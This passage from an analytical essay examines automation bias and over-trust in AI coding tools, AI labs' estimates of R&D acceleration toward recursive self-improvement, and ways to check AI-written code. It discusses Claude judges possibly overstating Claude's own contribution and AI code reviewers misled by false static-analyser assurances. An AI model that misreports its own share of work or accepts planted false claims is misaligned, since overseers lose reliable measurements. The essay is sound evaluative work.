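| They use AI more than necessary, to meet their organisation's expectations | 52% |
| Their employer judges them on how much they use AI rather than on the quality of their work | 47% |
| They fear losing their job if they do not use AI | 37% |

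Adaptavist published the survey and presumably paid for it. The company has an interest in the result because it sells services to development teams, and its spokesman used the findings to argue that companies should invest more in developers' working conditions, an argument that helps its business.

Sugue opens the article by suggesting that half of developers use AI mainly to show managers they are adopting it. The 52% figure supports a weaker claim, since a developer who uses AI for good reasons all week and once for show could give the same answer. Developers also judge for themselves what counts as "more than necessary", so one who underestimates the tool may count useful work as unnecessary.

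The survey is nevertheless some evidence that pressure to use AI extends well beyond Amazon and Meta. Many of the respondents also dislike the technology, and 33% said they would rid the world of AI if they could. It is hard to attribute heavy use by people who dislike AI to over-trust. The survey had no question about whether the pressure makes them check AI-written code less carefully, so its results don't show how much of the extra use leads to flawed software.

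### The employers' case

Employers have a good reason to push engineers to use AI coding tools, because the incentives that make engineers skip checks can also make them avoid useful tools. Suppose an engineer would lose two hours a week for ten weeks while she learned to use a coding agent well, and would then save three hours a week. Over a 50-week year she would gain 100 hours. But if she has a deadline in three months, she would be 11 hours behind when it arrives, so she puts off learning, and after that deadline there will be another. The firm would benefit if she learned to use the agent, but she is the one who would lose time now.

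A company that waits for volunteers may therefore lose the benefit of a good tool, as happened at the paper mill Lee and See describe. Amazon makes a similar argument in its memo, telling staff to "take the time to learn" or risk "being left behind", as quoted in TechRadar's *Amazon warns engineers just using more AI doesn't make them more productive*. The findings of He and colleagues also fit, since most of the gain in output at the company they studied came with further use of AI rather than when developers first tried it.

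Better models strengthen the argument, because an engineer who gave up on an assistant in early 2025 won't find out how good its successors are unless something makes her try again.

This case supports giving engineers time to practise, and perhaps requiring them to try a new tool, but it does much less to justify ranking them by how many tokens they use. Under a weekly target like Amazon's, an engineer who uses AI on Monday gains nothing by using it again on Tuesday. A leaderboard rewards every extra token, so engineers who have already learned the tool have as much reason to inflate their counts as those who haven't. Even a weekly target can't make anyone learn, since a single trivial question satisfies it. An employer who wants engineers to practise could instead extend their deadlines while they learn, which would remove their reason for putting it off.

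## AI laboratories judging their own coding tools

Like Amazon's engineers, engineers at AI laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI work with AI tools that their employer sells. These laboratories also train the models inside the tools and use them heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median member of the company's research staff was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices.

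Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing the model's abilities and risks. In several of these cards, it has reported staff estimates of their own productivity as evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research. If staff misjudge how much a coding tool helps them, that error can end up in a safety assessment.

### Why errors matter in both directions

Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles how fast AI capabilities improve. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, by the time it reaches this threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

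Suppose AI has doubled the pace of development, so a new model that would have taken a year will take six months. Managers who think the pace has quadrupled will promise the model in three months and miss the date. Those who think the pace hasn't changed will plan to have safeguards ready in a year, six months after the model arrives.

### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts only lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have said 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and because some of the remaining lines came from other software, not people.

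People easily confuse the two figures. The Decoder ran a headline about the same article saying that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the 90% claim, which was made about seven months after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would reach that level within three to six months. Google's figure for its own new code is 75%, but it may count different things again, so it doesn't show that Google relies on AI less than Anthropic does. Like other proxy measures, these shares also don't measure speed.

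Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies a large gain. If coding took half of a researcher's time and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding would let her finish only twice as many projects and use only twice as much code. If she merges eight times as much, either the extra code is replacing some of the other work or much of it is worth less.

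If code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, as Kwa assumes, researchers' effective output more than doubles in every model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree. One reader replied that when code is easier to produce, people test more ideas but don't find good ones any more often, which would explain the extra code even if the gain were much smaller. The dispute depends on how much the additional code is worth, which a count of lines doesn't measure.

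Anthropic's evidence on the quality of Claude's code is partly opinion. In the main text of its article, Anthropic says that its staff don't fully agree, but that many believe Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. In a highlighted summary beside the text, it leaves out the disagreement and presents the parity as a fact. Readers who see only the summary will mistake an opinion held by many staff, though perhaps not most, for a measurement.

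Anthropic found that an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website before they were released, and missed the rest. This result is firmer because Anthropic already knew about the bugs, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing flaws in new code. It shows that Claude can catch faults that excellent engineers miss. Anthropic doesn't mention how many false alarms the review would have raised.

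### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's research and development Claude does. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

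In August, Claude led 26% of the work, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

These numbers don't translate directly into speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of staff time and now takes none, staff would do the same work in 74% of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because supervision takes time. The rise from under 1% may also exaggerate the change. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to AL4.

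IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then assigned the rating. If Claude tends to overstate its own part in a piece of work, both steps could carry that error into the ratings.

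Anthropic has tested another of its Claude judges for favouritism. It took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unproductive next step and asked various Claude models what they would do. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then picked the better step. It picked the suggestion from Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's step had been a good one, it picked the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge evidently doesn't always pick Claude's suggestion, though it could still lean slightly towards Claude in both sets. The test also doesn't cover the index, where Claude judges how much of a task it did rather than which of two steps is better.

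### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term to mean AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Over the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is compatible with the claim, since an intern works under direction. But a manager who plans to hand over a task and collect the result two days later, without giving any direction in between, is expecting more than OpenAI has claimed.

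OpenAI also used an AI system to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. For example, if 50 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. If OpenAI applied the same rules throughout and the share of uncertain outcomes didn't change, the rise it reports in success rates is more informative than any single rate.

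OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. The figure measures how long agents run, so an agent that took twice as long to do the same job would raise it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns against reading it as the number of researchers that agents could replace.

Some of OpenAI's other evidence doesn't depend on a model's verdict or on anyone's estimate of time saved. Researchers have been posting fewer questions in an internal technical support channel, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments. Researchers probably get answers from agents instead. It is harder to tell whether those answers are right, because a researcher who gets a plausible wrong answer also stops asking. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also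 grown. It expects research as a whole to speed up less than these figures suggest.

### Open-ended research without a human

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an outside study by Kirgis and colleagues, tested whether agents can do research when nobody directs them. The researchers gave the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers.

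The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

Anthropic reports much better results from a project in which it asked Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

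The agents in Anthropic's project could check each idea against a score, while those in the NeurIPS test had to satisfy experts who knew the subject. That may explain the different outcomes, but so may the choice of problems. The study by Kirgis and colleagues covers only two papers, and authors who have settled on their own answer might judge a different approach harshly. Its findings don't contradict OpenAI's claim about an intern, which concerns well-defined tasks with a human in charge, but they are evidence against reading "leads 26% of the work" as "could do a quarter of the research alone".

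### Staff surveys in system cards

METR points out that Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used surveys of fewer than 20 people. In a group this small, one person can change the result a great deal. If 17 people say AI has doubled their output and an eighteenth says it has multiplied theirs by 20, the median is 2 but the mean is 3. A comment that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong gives similar figures for heavy users from one of the cards, with a median of 2 and a mean above 3.

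METR criticised the use of this survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered models up to Opus 4.6. METR (2026) concluded that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. People also find such questions hard to answer accurately, as METR's trial of experienced developers had shown. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

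For Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that their output was about four times what it would have been without AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded some of the gains from tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic thought the true figure was "somewhat lower" and cited METR's research as a reason. It described the poll's method in more detail in the card for its next model, Opus 4.7.

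A larger poll reduces the influence of any one person, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most people share.

By July 2026, Anthropic was separately answering two questions that METR had wanted it to distinguish. Its card for Claude Opus 5 says the model is not close to substituting for Anthropic's research staff and does not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

### How Anthropic's verdict changed

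The table follows the second of those answers over the next four months.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic's card for Opus 5 | Below the threshold |
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Its models had not reached the threshold |
| September | Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 | No sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI |
| By early November | Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5 | Progress about 1.7 times as fast as before |
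| 5 November | METR's assessment | About twice as fast, but possibly 1.3 or 3 times |
| 9 November | Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The September finding was consistent with AI having made some difference. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the Opus 5.5 card includes an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

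Anthropic invited METR to examine its claims, and METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one. Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

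Staff gave a far higher number in informal polls and interviews. Users of the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

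The staff may still be roughly right about their own work. If, for illustration, staff work takes 55% of a project's time and waiting for experiments to run takes 45%, speeding up the staff work twelvefold would make the whole project only about twice as fast. An executive who took the twelvefold figure for the company's pace of progress would seriously overestimate that pace, even if every employee had answered accurately.

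METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes about 80% of it to AI. If the pace of progress doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast, though METR's margin of error is much wider than the gap between 1.8 and 2. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in research that is harder to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

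Outsiders can't fully check this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it’s hard to say exactly how much".

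The November filing is less of a reversal than it looks. Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner notes that the determination can therefore be true alongside the card for Mythos 5.2, which concerns a single model. But a determination based on expectations depends on how well Anthropic's staff judge tools that don't exist yet.

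The August report may have underestimated the acceleration in the same summer that Anthropic's staff were reporting enormous gains. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but think those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

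People outside the company made similar mistakes. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. A reader who discounted every laboratory claim because of the early-2025 trial would have been too sceptical by late 2026.

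### What would show bias

The laboratories gain customers and investors if people believe their tools work well. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, cites this kind of interest to cast doubt on Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the company's shares began trading. The post's better argument, which doesn't depend on Anthropic's commercial interests, is that no outsider saw the original date, so nobody can verify the delay.

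Commercial interest also does not reliably predict whether an estimate is too high or too low. A high estimate of AI's contribution helps to sell coding tools, but it can also oblige Anthropic to adopt costly safeguards sooner. Anthropic's published estimates of 1.5 and 1.7 were below METR's central figure of 1.9, while its staff's estimates were far above it. New data could explain the small gap between the published figures and METR's, and the staff were answering a different question, so neither comparison shows bias.

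Tests in which the right answer doesn't depend on the laboratory's opinion would provide better evidence. To test its index, Anthropic could take a random sample of tasks and have the staff who did them rate Claude's contribution without seeing Claude's ratings. If Claude's ratings were consistently higher and recordings of the work supported the staff, that would show bias in Claude's ratings. A laboratory could also record its estimate of acceleration before each outside assessment begins. If its estimates repeatedly erred in the same direction, the errors would be hard to attribute to chance.

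Automation bias among the staff needs a separate test, because people can misjudge a tool's effect on speed without deferring to its answers. Researchers could adapt the labelling experiments on code reviewers by planting errors in analyses of research results, then telling half of the staff that Claude wrote the analyses and the rest that a colleague did.

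## What reduces unearned trust

Warning people that a tool makes mistakes is not enough to prevent over-trust. The students in Skitka's flight experiment knew the aid could be wrong but still followed about two-thirds of its false directives. Researchers have had more success by changing how people check a system's work, although they tested these changes in tasks involving meals, mazes and simulated flights, not code. The case for changing how software teams and managers work rests mostly on reasoning.

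### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that pushes someone to think a decision through instead of following habit. Doctors use checklists and short pauses this way when diagnosing patients. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea on 199 people from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

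Each participant did two rounds with different designs. In some rounds, the suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In others, participants had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Some rounds had no AI.

| Average result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion after an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
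| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | no AI to follow | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Rated the system as complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Trusted the suggestions (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The obstacles more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on the same meals. Over all meals, the obstacles made almost no difference, so they must have led people to make fewer right choices when the AI was right. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that people chose correctly in those cases about 72% of the time without an obstacle and 67% with one. Cognitive forcing is most useful where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

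Where the extra effort falls also matters. When Beck and colleagues made people type a replacement for each suggestion they rejected, people corrected fewer errors. Having to type a replacement made it harder to disagree with the AI, while the obstacles in the meal experiment came before people saw the AI's suggestion.

According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The averages only partly support this. People found the designs with obstacles more complex, but the differences in trust and willingness to use them could be due to chance. There was a clearer pattern across individuals: those who trusted or liked the system less tended to do better when it was wrong.

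An engineer could apply the idea by listing the cases a function must handle before she opens the agent's version. If she has written "log users out after 60 minutes", she can check a session length of 3600 against it. This would take a few minutes per change. Buçinca and colleagues found no clear difference between the three obstacles, so their results don't show that deciding first works better than a short wait. Their experiment took only about 15 minutes, whereas an engineer who has to make such a list every day may start to fill it in without thinking.

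### Explanations that are easy to check

In many experiments, people accepted just as many wrong AI answers with explanations as without them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that this is because checking the explanation often took as much effort as doing the task. They tested this idea in five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked one, usually with 80% accuracy.

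Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. If the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. In the largest mazes (50 squares wide), people accepted fewer wrong exits when they could see the route. In smaller mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", did no better than no explanation, because people still had to trace the route themselves.

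In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit.

Money also helped in an experiment with 114 people, who accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Beck and colleagues had found no effect from a bonus, but they paid it only to the most accurate tenth of participants. People may therefore check more when each check is likely to earn them money.

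When an assistant describes its code in a paragraph, the engineer has to match each sentence to the code, much like someone with written directions. An example input with its actual output, or a link to the line of documentation that gives the session length in minutes, would be easier to check. However, the explanations in the maze experiments always exposed the AI's error to anyone who looked, whereas an assistant that misunderstands a requirement may repeat the misunderstanding in a clear explanation of its code.

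### Having to justify the result

People may also check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a simulated-flight experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). Participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall.

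Accountability did not work as well with professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, though pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same association among both students and pilots. But careful people may both feel accountable and check more, so the feeling may not cause the checking. Making pilots accountable may have had no significant effect because they already felt very accountable.

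Accountability may matter most when the tool is unreliable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. However, in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, a study of 40 people working with an AI agent, those who expected to justify their strategy took longer to make decisions.

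For an engineer, the closest equivalent to the successful experiment is a reviewer who asks how she knows her change is right. A company policy stating that engineers are responsible for AI-written code may help much less, because it doesn't require them to explain their changes. It also matters what the engineer has to justify, since a manager who asks only why a change is late gives her a reason to check less.

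### Smaller changes, separate tests and evidence

Teams can also make each change easier to review by keeping it small. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that reviews at Apache, a large open-source project, were small and frequent. It also cites a Microsoft study in which work kept apart from the main code for a long time took nearly nine extra days to merge. Neither finding shows that reviewers catch more flaws in smaller changes, but a reviewer can reject one small change without holding up the rest.

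Splitting work into smaller changes adds review time. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to understand the purpose of any change and another minute for every ten lines. One 600-line change takes her 65 minutes, while six 100-line changes take 90. She may also miss a flaw that arises only when two of the pieces work together.

Tests are more useful if their author works from the requirement and hasn't seen the code. For example, an engineer who reads in the documentation that the session length is in minutes could write a test that moves the clock forward 61 minutes and expects the user to be logged out. The test would fail if the agent had entered 3600, the number of seconds in an hour. Asking a second AI model to write the tests would be cheaper, but it might misread the requirement in the same way.

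The evidence attached to a pull request should be quick to check, for the reason Vasconcelos and colleagues give. If an agent only states that "all tests pass", the reviewer has to trust it or rerun the tests. With a link to the automated test run, she can see within seconds whether the tests passed and which cases they covered. Preparing this evidence takes time, but the team saves time overall if it spares several reviewers from working out the same thing.

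### Why a second checker may add little

A common response to errors is to add a second person. Amazon, for example, reportedly began requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes, though it denies this. But in simulated flights, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews missed unannounced events and followed false directives as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow false directives, but no less likely to miss events. This is a reason not to expect too much from user training, such as the qualification standards that the policy research centre CSET recommends in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

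A second checker can also make the first one less careful, because people feel less responsible for shared work. For this reason, Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision. Suppose an author finds 60% of the flaws in her own changes, and a senior engineer finds half of those that remain. Together they find 80%. If the author relies on her colleague and finds only 15%, together they find 57.5%, slightly less than the 60% she would find working alone.

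Even two careful checkers help less if they tend to miss the same flaws. If they miss shares *m₁* and *m₂* of all flaws, then:

share that both miss = m₁ × m₂ + c

Here *c* is zero if the two checkers' errors are independent and positive if the checkers tend to miss the same flaws. The table shows three pairs of checkers. Each checker finds 70 of 100 flaws, so *m₁* and *m₂* are both 0.30.

| How their errors are related | c | Flaws that both miss |
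|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 9 |
| Both find all 50 easy flaws, and each finds 40% of the 50 hard ones | 0.09 | 18 |
| They find exactly the same flaws | 0.21 | 30 |

In the middle row, the checkers never speak to each other, but they still miss twice as many flaws as independent checkers would, because the same flaws are hard for both. In the bottom row, the second checker catches no flaws that the first one missed.

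A senior engineer adds most to a review when she knows something the author doesn't, such as how an older system depends on the code. Reviewers should also read a change separately before they discuss it, so that one person's opinion doesn't shape what the other looks for. Research cited by Kamalı and colleagues found that people in formal code inspections caught most defects while preparing alone, not in the meeting.

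### AI reviewers that accept false assurances

An AI reviewer is cheap and doesn't get tired, but it may share the coding agent's errors. Kamalı and colleagues also cite a finding that reviewers with AI help noticed more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, which fits the complaints in Newman's survey about missed issues.

An AI reviewer may also rely too much on another tool. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested 11 language model configurations from four Chinese companies by having them look for security flaws in real C and C++ functions. Each function came in two versions, one with a flaw and one with it repaired. The models also received notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it.

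The researchers made some of the notes false. These notes claimed either that the flawed version had a safety check it lacked (a false assurance) or that the repaired version lacked a check it had (a false alarm). A model could detect either error by reading the function.

One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flaws when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. The false assurances significantly lowered detection in four of seven newer models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any model. The DeepSeek model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers, but false assurances in only 28%.

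When Liu and Gao asked the model to check each claim in a separate request, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. In its ordinary reviews, an assurance often seems to have led it to skip this check. The result resembles a human commission error, though the cause may differ.

Better instructions did not reliably improve detection. Presenting the assurances as claims that still needed checking raised detection from 64% to 82% in the first test. On new functions, it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note had no effect on false assurances, even when the line contradicted the note.

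Liu and Gao had more success when they checked the notes in a separate request and showed the reviewing model which claims the code contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model's rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance. The method doubles the number of requests to the model.

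The size of the problem remains uncertain. On the 300 new pairs, false assurances lowered the DeepSeek model's detection by six points compared with true notes, which could be due to chance. The second model's detection fell by 11 points. The models also received each function in isolation, and no model came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

A team can reduce this risk by giving the AI reviewer the requirement and the code, but not the coding agent's claim to have checked the permissions. Sumner similarly withheld the writer's reasoning from the AI reviewers of Bun. Using a different model for the review may also help, but only if it makes different mistakes. A team could check this by planting known flaws in test changes and counting how many both models miss.

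Jha and colleagues note that most proposed defences for AI-written software rely on a model's judgement. Access controls avoid this weakness because an agent without permission to delete a live system can't do so, even when the agent, the AI reviewer and the engineer all think the deletion is harmless.

### Better evidence for managers

A manager can measure a tool's effect on speed by choosing at random which tasks her teams do with it. METR's data suggest that one engineer would need about 400 tasks to detect a 19% slowdown, but 40 engineers could do ten each. The manager should include the hours others spend reviewing and fixing the code, or she will measure only the time saved by the engineer who wrote it. If the tool saves half an hour per task, doing 200 of the tasks without it takes an extra 100 hours. Engineers may also keep tasks out of the trial, as they did in METR's second one.

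Engineers are more likely to cooperate if nobody has to give up the tool. For example, a manager could ask them to list the necessary tests before reading the agent's code, for a randomly chosen half of the changes. Comparing the flaws in the two halves would show whether this form of cognitive forcing works for her engineers.

Tracing faults back to their origin helps managers notice more of a tool's failures. When a fault surfaces, someone can record which change introduced it, whether an agent wrote that code, and which tests and reviews it passed. To compare fault rates, the manager also needs to know what share of all changes are AI-written. If AI-written changes cause 60% of faults but make up 80% of all changes, they cause fewer than half as many faults per change as the others. The records will become unreliable if engineers expect blame for admitting that they used AI.

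Managers can also reward results instead of usage. An engineer who gets credit for a feature that customers use, and that still works three months later, has no reason to run up her token count. She also has more reason to check her work. However, managers have to wait to see the results, and rewarding trouble-free code may lead engineers to avoid difficult projects or argue about who caused a fault.

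### Auditing a sample of approved changes

These records omit flaws that nobody has noticed. To estimate how many there are, a manager can ask experienced engineers to thoroughly re-read a random sample of approved changes. The sample must be random because reviewing only changes that have already caused trouble would make the tool look worse than it is, and reviewing only changes that engineers volunteer would make it look better.

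Suppose the engineers re-read 100 approved AI-written changes and find serious flaws in 12, only two of which the team already knew about. The 95% confidence interval for the share of flawed changes is about 7% to 20%.

| | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Known flawed changes, of 100 | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated share of sound changes | 98% | 88% (95% interval: 80% to 93%) |

The 98% is apparent reliability. In its formula, *r* is 0.88 and *v*, the share of flaws that people had noticed, is 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. With only 12 flaws, the estimate of *v* is rough, and its interval runs from about 5% to 45%. But the team now knows that when it has noticed two flaws per hundred changes, there are probably many more that it hasn't noticed.

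The auditors will miss some flaws too. If they find 80% of them, the true number is about 15 and *r* is 0.85. The estimate also covers only code that passed review. If reviewers rejected another 20 flawed changes for every 100 they approved, the tool's own reliability was 88 out of 120, or 73%.

An audit of this size is too small for fine comparisons. If the engineers also re-read 100 changes written without AI and found eight flawed, the difference of four percentage points could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a true difference between 12% and 8% would take nearly 900 changes of each type.

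The audit can still be large enough to support a decision. If a one-hour check prevents 40 hours of trouble, as in the earlier example, it is worthwhile for the firm whenever more than 2.5% of changes have a serious flaw. The whole interval from 7% to 20% is above that threshold, so the manager should ask for more checking without waiting for a more precise estimate. At an hour per change, the audit takes 100 hours.

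### The cost of checking too much

The same calculation can show that a team should check less. When only 1% of changes have a serious flaw, a team that checks 1,000 changes for an hour each spends 600 more hours than it saves.

Extra checks can also make existing ones less effective. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had answered many permission prompts were less likely to refuse a dangerous command, so adding prompts for harmless actions could make people worse at noticing harmful ones. Mandatory reviews have a similar problem if they fill the queue with trivial changes and leave less time for risky ones.

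The amount of checking worth doing depends on how common flaws are and how much damage they could do. If a flaw in the payment system would take 2,000 hours to deal with, it is worth spending an hour on a check that would catch it, even if only one change in 1,000 has such a flaw. An automated test may be enough for a change to the colour of a button on an internal page.

A better model should change these decisions too. Suppose a team introduces thorough checks when 12% of its changes have serious flaws, and a year later the rate has fallen to 1%. Unless someone repeats the audit, the team will keep running checks it no longer needs. However, even an audit of 100 changes that found no serious flaws would leave an interval of 0% to about 4%, which includes the 2.5% threshold, so the team would need a larger sample to drop the checks safely.
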